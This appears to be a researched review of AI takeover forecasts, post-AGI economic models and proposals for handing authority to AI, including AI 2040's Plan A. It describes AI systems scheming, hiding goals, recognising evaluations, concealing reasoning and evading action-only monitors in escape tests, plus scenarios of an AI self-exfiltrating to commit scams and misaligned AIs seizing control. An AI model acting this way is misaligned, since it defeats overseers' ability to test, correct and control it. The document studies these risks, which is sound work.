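The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. METR studied only one company and would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Before the report, even the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. The team could not establish why its model had missed the acceleration, which makes the adjusted model's dates a little hard to trust. Still,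 the team's evidence is now about AI research itself rather than test scores, and it makes the early stages of the scenario much easier to believe.

The update includes less about the endings. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, so the authors want an industry-wide pause and an international agreement like the one in their later scenario, AI 2040. But a date for superhuman research is not a date for a takeover, because a takeover depends on AI's goals and on what people let it control, as well as on what it can do.

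### Extinction, disempowerment and "doom"

"P(doom)" is a popular name for someone's probability that AI will end very badly. It has no fixed meaning, and the published estimates cover at least four kinds of event:

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI seeking power | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5%, or 10% when the question mentions loss of control |
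| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 5% for each of 24 risks |

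One person could give very different answers to these questions without changing their mind. Suppose someone expects a 3% chance of extinction, a 7% chance that people survive but permanently lose control, and a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves survivors able to recover. They would put the chance of extinction at 3%, of existential catastrophe at 10%, and of mass death at 13%. A journalist could report any of these figures as that person's P(doom).

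Paul Christiano, who described how AI could take over gradually, published separate estimates for several outcomes in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, with about half of that 20% coming from takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within those ten years, more than double his figure for takeover. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century covers a different set of outcomes, which includes permanent dystopias but not every disaster that kills most people.

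*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith in treating permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, so someone could think disempowerment is likely but not terrible. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. Someone who expects AI to govern well might say 30%, which would reduce his original total from about 5% to under 2% even if they agreed with him about what AI will do.

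These estimates cover a deliberate handover least well. If a country's voters gave an AI permanent final authority and lived happily under it, the result would fall outside Carlsmith's argument, because nobody would have lost control unintentionally, and outside the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because nobody would have died. The AI researchers might have counted it as severe disempowerment or as an extremely good outcome, depending on which question they received and what they thought people had lost.

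## How economists and other forecasters see the same future

Most accounts of lost control begin with the goals an AI might have, or with what competition might push people to do. Economists usually begin with what it would cost to have a machine do a person's job and who would receive the income. Other forecasters look at how slowly earlier technologies spread, or write sets of scenarios for governments to plan around. In some of these futures, AI is as capable as in any of the takeover stories, but people still own it and governments still function.

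### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that in the long run AGI exists, so computers can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. These assumptions don't require AI to be superintelligent, or even cheap. He assumes a very large amount of computing could make up for the human touch of a good therapist.

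He divides work into bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which doesn't have to. He suggests that bottleneck work might include energy, logistics, science, policing and decision making, and that accessory work might include the arts, fine dining, religious organisations and even the courts.

In the model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AI produced the energy and only people delivered goods, energy would grow with computing power while deliveries stayed limited by the number of people. An extra delivery would soon be worth far more than an extra unit of energy, so it would be profitable to move some computers to deliveries. The same is true of every other bottleneck. Economists often reassure people by citing comparative advantage, which implies that even a less capable partner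 has something useful to offer in trade. Restrepo agrees that people would still have something to offer, but in the model they would not be the only ones able to do any essential job.

If decision making is a bottleneck, AI will do the work of deciding, which is different from having final authority. A company's board could let AI prepare every decision and keep the right to overrule it. The model doesn't describe who can overrule whom.

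Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output has a simple form:

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

$Y$ is output, $Q$ is the supply of computing power, and $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace all human work. $A$ is the output that each unit of computing produces. This assumes that all work is a bottleneck; people who do accessory work add somewhat less. Before AGI, more machines can make each worker more valuable. After AGI, a worker is worth exactly as much as the computing that would replace them, and adding computers doesn't change that amount. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy keeps expanding.

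As an illustration, let $A$ be 1, let human work be worth 100 units of computing, and let the supply of computing grow tenfold every decade:

| Years after AI takes over all bottleneck work | Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |
| 30 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 100 | 0.1% |

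Nobody's pay falls in this example, but after 20 years a 10% tax on computing income would raise 1,000, ten times total wages. People's living standards would depend far more on who owned the computers and what the government taxed than on anybody's job.

Restrepo gives no dates, but the figures he cites allow a rough calculation. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, and counts each person as equivalent to between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$. At the low end, eight billion people are equivalent to 8,000 times the existing computing capacity. For labour's share to fall to 1%, that capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold, which would take roughly 20 doublings, or 30 at the high end. If capacity doubled every year, that would mean two or three decades. But AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to replace a worker. A pocket calculator does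 arithmetic better than any accountant while using a tiny fraction of the computing a brain does, so the change could come much sooner.

### Would workers be worse off?

Restrepo proves that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. Since a competitive economy already uses its workers where they produce the most, the AGI economy must pay them at least what they would earn in the zone.

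The proof's baseline is an economy with no computing power at all, so it doesn't rule out losses for workers who earn more today because they use computers. Restrepo also points out that the argument fails if the AGI economy uses up some finite resource that people need. Land is an obvious candidate, as in the example of an AI company outbidding wheat farmers. A zone without AGI would also need somebody to defend it.

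The path to this end point could be smooth or very rough. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over each worker's tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least computing, and total wages never fall. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is scarce, each breakthrough can put people out of work immediately. Workers whose jobs happen to resist automation longest earn a large premium in the meantime, then lose it. Restrepo thinks workers would find this second path uncertain and unfair, since their fortunes would depend largely on luck.

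He also lets AI do scientific research. Output then grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of computing power and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grows by 20% a year and $\beta$ is 2, output grows by 30%. Restrepo concludes that this is fast growth but not an explosion, which would require an explosion in computing power. However, he takes the growth of computing as given. Good's argument was that machines would design better machines, and AI that improved chips or built chip factories would raise $g_Q$ itself. The model therefore can't count as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

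### Korinek and Suh's race

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus more on the transition. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation advances from the simplest to the most complex. Each newly automated task pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. Investment in new machines makes those remaining tasks more valuable, which raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

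Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if human ability has a limit and AI reaches it. Korinek and Suh simulate three scenarios, in which AGI arrives in 20 years, in five years, or, under business as usual, never. Wages eventually collapse in both scenarios where AGI arrives, and they can start to fall before AI is able to do everything. Automating research might raise the income of workers as well as owners. Resources that nobody can make more of, such as land, would make workers worse off.

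Korinek and Suh find a wage collapse and Restrepo finds higher wages partly because they use different baselines. Consider a worker who could earn $20,000 a year without computers, earns $60,000 with them, and would earn $30,000 once AI could do the whole job. With AGI, this person would earn 50% more than they could without computers but 50% less than they earn now, and they would notice the cut.

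### Why capital could matter more

There is a good argument that money will become more important after AGI, although some people expect it to matter less because there will be plenty of everything. At present, exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy. A rich investor may fail to recognise talent, may not find enough of it, or may discover that the best people prefer their own projects. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money to spend, but SpaceX got well ahead.

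AI would remove most of these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run any number of copies of the best system. Money would buy results much more directly, and talented people without it would lose their usual way of overtaking those who have it. A basic income might end poverty and still leave the ranking of families by wealth almost unchanged, with those who owned the right assets when AGI arrived staying at the top.

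Restrepo's model supports a narrower version of this argument, because nearly all income in the model goes to the owners of computing power. Other kinds of capital may do badly. Shares in a chain of language schools, for example, might be worthless. The argument also depends on owners keeping their property. Drago and Laine's worry about governments that live on AI revenue applies to investors as well as workers, since such a government might have little reason to respect the property of people it no longer needed. In that case, owning capital could matter enormously for a few decades and then matter much less than controlling the police.

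### The case for AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing, but they reject the idea that greater ability quickly brings social change or power.

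Their case begins with the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage can move only so fast. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't risk crashes to train them.

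Mistakes in high-stakes work slow the adoption of AI further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, and it missed two thirds of cases. One clue it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless to a doctor trying to diagnose sepsis. Even where AI is harmless and popular, people may use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

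Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control without trusting an AI's values or approving its every action. Organisations can audit it, monitor it, restrict what it can reach, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. A growing share of human jobs would consist of telling AI what to do and checking on it, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep control, because unreliable AI loses customers. For example, the cautious self-driving company Waymo pulled ahead of its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. Regulators would have to step in where the market fails, as they admit it has with social media. Their analysis excludes military AI.

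They also think "superintelligence" is a confused idea and that we should look at power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Knowledge and tools give people today vastly more power than their distant ancestors had with nearly the same brains. So they think the right comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI, and they expect AI to be far ahead in few real tasks. Chess is one such task, but they don't expect the same for elections, which depend heavily on chance that calculation can't remove. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

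This is a fair objection to anyone who imagines a superintelligence facing unaided humans. It is less helpful on who decides. If a company's director accepts everything an AI suggests, the two together may do as well as the AI alone, but the director adds almost nothing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The post objects that such an AI would be close to AGI. Deferring that much would also leave the executives with formal authority but very little real authority, even if the technology had spread in the normal way.

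### How it has held up in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI capability are out of date. In their 2025 essay, they thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) repeated their view that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and had sped up the company's research considerably. "Nowhere close" is therefore no longer accurate, although the loop is incomplete because people at Anthropic still choose the direction of research.

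The claims about adoption have held up better. The two authors had predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025. They could point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Governments show a similar pattern. Nearly all of those the OECD surveyed use AI somewhere, but only a minority use it for policymaking. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable, though this is an observer's impression rather than a measurement.

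AI companies are the main exception, because their own research is probably the easiest place for AI to spread. The work is digital, software can test much of the output, and the users built the tool themselves. Rapid adoption there also matters most to the takeover argument, which depends on AI speeding up AI research and doesn't require hospitals to adopt it.

Their expectations about control have a mixed record too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it important decisions. Australia's faulty Robodebt scheme is a counterexample. In the OpenAI incident, an automatic cut-off of the kind they recommend could have stopped the misbehaving agent much sooner. Both cases support their view that institutions choose whether to keep control, but give much less support to the hope that institutions will do so in time.

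Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include studying the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they now stress that institutions need serious reform. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. The framework therefore offers little guidance about the future that worries its critics most.

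*AI is not normal technology* makes the simpler objection that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Gradual disempowerment is an example, because it could take decades and pass through every stage of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption gives people more time, but they still have to use that time to keep control.

### Five scenarios for Europe

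In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios, each with two endings, to help policymakers test their plans. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI comes to automate its own development and whether one developer or many lead it.

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Useful training data runs short and AI agents remain unreliable | Cheap, modest AI spreads widely | Freely available agents set off a wave of cybercrime |
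| Big AI | A few American companies sell agents that still need supervision | European and open models preserve some choice | Five companies dominate and threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself to outside servers and makes $140,000 from scams and theft, which frightens governments into cooperating | A treaty licenses advanced AI and taxes it at 25% | The United States and China slide back into competition |
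| Arms race | Both countries run secret national AI projects | War over Taiwan, with largely automated command | An uneasy truce among three blocs |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | People grow rich and lose most of their influence | Misaligned AIs take control |

The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 ($2^9$) possible sets of answers. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts, none of them working in the industry, then commented on drafts.

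The centre considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it. The number of bad endings doesn't show how likely they are, because the team left out some futures that it considered less useful to plan for. For instance, it thought powerful open models might well not lead to large-scale misuse, but wrote only about cases where they do.

The Take-off scenario is the most relevant to who makes decisions. By 2030, before the scenario splits into two endings, human leaders mostly approve what AI recommends because they have learned that it is nearly always right. In the happier ending, the economy grows by more than 10% a year, most countries pay a basic income, and AI coordinates something close to a world government. The AIs consult people but no longer act only in human interests. In the other ending, the AIs had been hiding their real goals. They kill or replace political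 leaders and build a joint successor, which keeps people in comfortable enclosures with a combined area the size of North America. By 2196, only 220 million people are left. People have lost real authority in both endings, and only the AIs' goals determine which ending occurs.

Events have made some of the five scenarios look more plausible than others. In Plateau, progress levels off during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In Take-off, AI makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, which is slightly below Lifland and colleagues' November estimate for Anthropic alone.

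### Who enforces ownership?

Economists have good reasons to hold property rights and government fixed in their models. A model that let everything change at once would predict nothing, and stable ownership has long been a sensible assumption in most rich countries. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through universal dividends or by treating computing power as a partly public resource. Both ideas require a government that is still able and willing to tax the most powerful companies in history. Without one, his predictions about who receives the income could be wrong even if his predictions about output are right.

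Kulveit and colleagues start from the outcome of his model and argue that institutions would then stop serving people. The economics does not show that this follows. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. This is evidence that political influence can survive without economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, many of them the pensioners' own children, and no country has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when it needed almost none of them.

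| Approach | Capability | Speed | Ownership | Politics | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, given enough computing | No dates, and growth follows computing power | Secure, with nearly all income going to owners of computing | A government able to share the income | AI's goals, and who controls the government |
| Korinek and Suh | AGI in five years, in 20 or never | A race between automation and investment | Secure | Stable | What people do politically when wages collapse |
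| Capital after AGI | AI replaces nearly all labour | Fast enough for today's fortunes to matter | Secure, with early owners staying ahead | Governments have less reason to invest in people | Whether anyone would still respect owners' claims |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Rising, but rarely far beyond people who use AI | Decades | Much as now, with a risk of concentration | Institutions adapt and keep control | Military AI, and the world after recursive self-improvement |
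| Centre for Future Generations | Anything from a plateau to superintelligence | Mostly the years to 2032 | From open models to a handful of companies | Rivalry or cooperation between states | Probabilities, and most slower changes |
| Accounts of lost control | AI can replace people in most roles or overpower them | From months to decades | May become worthless or unenforceable | May stop serving people | Usually wages, prices and the ordinary delays of adoption |

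## How a planned handover would work

Economists usually assume that people will keep governing a world full of capable AI. Some AI safety researchers doubt that people could, and think it may be better for people to hand over part of their authority deliberately. In 2026 these researchers worked out in some detail what to hand over, in what order and on what evidence.

### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

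In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind AI 2027, distinguished two kinds of handover. People hand over trust when they let an AI reach a position where it could do them great harm and they couldn't stop it. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the choices, even if a human still signs whatever it recommends.

A government can hand over trust to an AI without handing over decisions, and vice versa. If an AI guards the government's computers and could take them over in a night, but ministers still write the budget, the government has handed over trust but no decisions. It has handed over decisions but very little trust if an AI with limited abilities sets the budget and any technician could unplug it.

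An AI can also be trustworthy and still be a bad choice to put in charge. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit hiring a chief executive. The board may be certain that a candidate will never lie to it and will leave when asked, yet turn her down because her priorities would take the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want.

He and his colleagues expect AI companies to start trusting AIs while the AIs are still dangerous, yet to keep people involved in decisions long after those people have stopped contributing anything. For a while, the world might run the full risk of a takeover but get few of the benefits of better decisions.

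Critics find the idea of handing over trust too vague. A company's employees could destroy it by all acting together, but nobody would say the shareholders had given up control, because pay, law and the difficulty of conspiring make such sabotage very unlikely. These critics would rather ask how much oversight people have and how many independent AIs would have to cooperate against them. Those are probably better questions for someone designing safeguards. But Kokotajlo's distinction does expose the common mistake of assuming that people are safe because they still make the important decisions.

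### The case for deferring to AI on safety

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes the fullest argument for a handover. As AI improves, developers who check all its work fall behind those who don't. The restrictions that would contain a hostile AI also stop working once it is capable enough. People would then need AIs they could trust to design their own successors, choose a strategy, and deal with outside threats such as rival projects and engineered diseases. Redwood Research thinks handing over is probably the best option if nobody can gain more time, but it describes the risks as huge and would much prefer to slow down.

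The AIs would have to meet several conditions:

- They aren't scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing aims of their own.
- They try their best even on work that people can't check, such as judging a theory of alignment that no experiment can settle.
- They are competent and wise enough to foresee safety problems and to know when to stop, with little feedback to tell them whether they are right.
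- They continue to accept correction from a chosen group of people or a human institution.

Humans would still decide long-run questions, including how to govern the Earth. This would formally be delegation, but once people could no longer control the AIs by force, the limits on the AIs' authority would hold only because the AIs respected them.

Redwood Research would defer to the weakest AIs that could do the job, roughly as capable as the best human experts, because smarter ones would be harder to check and better at scheming. These AIs might still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

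The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned if they could make their successors better aligned than themselves. For example, if the first generation had 10 units of misalignment and each generation passed on 80% of its flaws, about 1 unit would remain after ten generations. If each passed on 110%, there would be about 26. Redwood Research calls the situation in which flaws shrink a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach. An AI repairing its successor has to rely on its own judgment, which may contain the flaw it is looking for.

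Keeping each generation of AI safe takes research effort that rivals could spend on making theirs more capable. Redwood Research guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, counted from when people already have AIs worth deferring to. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo scoffed at the idea of solving alignment in three months, but he was talking mostly about how to get such AIs.

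### How much research AI already leads

AI companies have begun to hand over some of this work. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of its AI research and development was 26% in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is a rough guide at best.

Google DeepMind described a slower change in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company found no significant speedup in its AI progress. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Google's and Anthropic's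 percentages measure different things, so they can't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

In Kokotajlo's terms, Anthropic has handed over more trust than decisions. People there still choose the direction of research and decide when to release a model, but they read at most one in a million of their internal agents' transcripts.

Redwood's conditions are meant for a deliberate decision, with somebody responsible for checking them. If managers instead delegate one task at a time to keep up with a rival, they may never check whether the AI is scheming. Apollo Research has warned that this gradual delegation could continue until no human remains in the loop.

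### Plan A begins with counting chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a much slower route called Plan A. Thomas Larsen is the lead author, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They recommend Plan A rather than predict it, but they do try to predict what would happen if governments followed it. According to the project's announcement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in their story without Plan A.

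The plan depends on an agreement in 2029 between the United States and China. Chinese leaders accept because they fear unrest and uncontrolled AI too, and because they are losing the race. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement relies on things that inspectors can count. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the steps:

1. Every company that has bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips declares them. Suppliers declare their sales, so that analysts can compare the lists.
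2. Each country inspects the other's datacentres. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.
3. All training of new models pauses. Companies can keep running the models they have, and both sides install devices in each other's datacentres to detect secret training.
4. Most other countries join. Training resumes in 2030 under joint rules.

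Counting chips is feasible because so few factories make advanced ones, and because a large datacentre uses as much electricity as a city. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous lead. The plan is therefore to finish within a decade or two, before such a project succeeds or the agreement collapses for ordinary political reasons.

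### A slower decade with explosive growth

Under this plan, companies improve AI from 2030 to 2035 only as fast as regulators allow. They stop when it matches top human experts in every field, and spend the next several years using it to work on alignment. Researchers don't assume that these AIs are loyal, so they keep them in datacentres with so little bandwidth that copying a model out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. They also build some misaligned AIs on purpose to study whether they could escape. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

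Even during the slowdown, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the share of work that AI and robots do, measured by its value, rises from 20% that year to 85% in 2035. The scenario has been revised since July, and accounts of employment in it differ. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036 and 2037, while Hamamoto found an employment rate of 17% in 2038.

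Fees on computing power and robots fund a "citizen's dividend" for every American adult. In Hamamoto's account, it begins at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. People in other countries receive an average of only $9,000 by then, which the authors call a concession to political reality. The authors took these figures from their own economic model and are much less confident in the exact amounts than in the general picture.

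Growth that fast could start another arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much ($1.25^{10}$), and America could crush its rival. Countries therefore agree to limit growth to one doubling a year.

### Keeping power dispersed

If one company had the only superintelligence, its owners could rule everyone else even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making companies publish almost all their research, while keeping customers' conversations private. Dozens of competitors in many countries then catch up, and outsiders can check whether a company has trained its AI to be secretly loyal to its chief executive.

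Under the plan, companies don't publish the finished models themselves, because anyone with a copy could remove its safeguards, and a secret project could use it to catch up and race ahead. *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan, quotes the authors' estimate that without limits, AI would take only two months to go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence.

Under the plan's system of "mutually assured compute destruction", China builds its new datacentres in Canada and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. A new race would then start with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal.

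If the destruction failed, however, the race would be much faster than the one the agreement stopped. Kokotajlo accepts that countries might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The researcher Tom Davidson compares this hardware to dry tinder. The threat may also lose credibility as the economy comes to depend on AI, because a government would be more reluctant to destroy the machines that do most of its country's work than to destroy a research cluster.

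### What passes to AI in 2040

In the scenario, alignment is a mature science by 2038, and people begin to trust the AIs in 2039. Alexander imagines billions of AIs doing tens of billions of years' worth of research. In the best case, they replace today's poorly understood models with a design that mathematicians can prove things about. Regulators gradually relax their limits on the AIs, and people hand over institutions and equipment until they could no longer shut all the AIs down.

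Alexander describes this as handing over the "sovereignty layer" of government while people keep the "policy layer". Presidents and parliaments still set taxes and run schools, while aligned AIs control the nuclear missiles. The AIs refuse if a leader tries to stage a coup or launch the missiles for no reason. The justification is that by 2040 most of the remaining danger comes from people, who might break the agreement or start a war.

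This handover is much narrower than letting AI set the budget, but it includes final authority over force. Whoever has that authority can also decide which questions are matters of policy and which are matters of sovereignty. If a parliament voted to take the missiles back, the AIs would have to judge whether the vote was legitimate or the first stage of a coup, and nobody could appeal their decision.

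The AIs don't have to start building superintelligence right away. In the story they start soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for "narrative flow" and that they should wait until 2100 if they need to.

### The authors' odds, and their critics

Eli Lifland, another author, compared Plan A with the alternatives, assuming a government starts attempting each one in early 2029. Hamamoto reports the estimates, along with the range of probabilities five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

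| Plan | Avoids a takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
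| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Lifland's estimate leaves a 28% chance of takeover, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for other groups to work out rival plans in as much detail, because most proposals are too abstract for anyone to find their hidden problems.

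The AI Futures Project paid the researcher Richard Ngo to criticise its drafts, and he published his remaining objections in the essay *Selective Optimism*. He complained that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only to be realistic. The handover is the clearest example. Giving up control within two years of a new science of alignment would leave most people no time to understand the change, let alone consent to it. The handover also seems to put international regulators in charge of a choice that Ngo would leave to each country's citizens. He advised removing every date after the agreement.

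Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and Larsen directed readers to a supplement that separates the hopes from the forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks a scenario needs dates because critics would otherwise dismiss it as too vague. These are reasonable answers about what the authors meant, but they don't explain how billions of people would agree to the handover.

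Ngo also thought the plan overemphasized a race with China. He expects AI to cause so much trouble at home that both governments will become cautious, and he thinks a treaty would be more durable if it were based on domestic laws. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race. But by late July, Kokotajlo was recommending that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, which is closer to Ngo's view.

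Their third disagreement is about speed. Ngo pointed out that AI's test scores have increased far more than its effects on the world, and he doubts that power will change hands as suddenly as the authors expect. Kokotajlo answered that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one. The recent acceleration at Anthropic supports him on that point, though it doesn't show that factories, armies and governments will change as fast.

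Other critics doubt that the agreement would happen or last. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a story can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. It also notes that the plan's authors themselves estimate a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Ramez Naam objects that such strict control of computing would be authoritarian whatever its purpose. Nate Soares of MIRI likes the plan more than any other he has seen, but expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would frighten governments into a complete halt.

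### Checking whether an AI deserves trust

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't directly measure whether an AI has good intentions. Researchers mostly judge an AI by testing its behavior and reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and both methods are becoming less reliable.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good results less informative, though it isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything, since an honest model can also notice a test.

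Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model doesn't recognise the test and passes 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 7%. If it recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. Repeating the test a hundred times wouldn't help much, because the model would recognise it every time.

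A model's written reasoning could reveal a plan that its good behaviour hides. But the institute also found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

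Plan A relies heavily on monitors being able to read this reasoning. It assumes that companies will keep the reasoning readable once they no longer have to race, which is plausible because a slightly less efficient model would then put them at little disadvantage. Without an agreement, companies have much less reason to accept the lost efficiency.

Apollo Research reported that standard tests failed to pick out models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Passing a test that could reliably pick them out would be much better evidence for a handover than a long record of good behaviour, although deliberately misaligned models may differ from ones that went wrong by accident. Kokotajlo worries that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Plan A's *Executive summary* similarly identifies a harmful design that gets through every safeguard as the most concerning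 failure.

Even with better tests, people would still have to interpret the results. A regulator who has promised a handover by 2040 may be tempted to call an ambiguous finding reassuring, and inspecting datacentres cannot prevent that.

### Taking authority back

Before 2040, Plan A protects revocability mainly through hardware. Regulators steer companies towards improving AI with larger training runs rather than cleverer methods, because people can switch off a datacentre but can't take back a method once it has been published. After the handover, that protection is gone, and people could take authority back only if the AIs let them.

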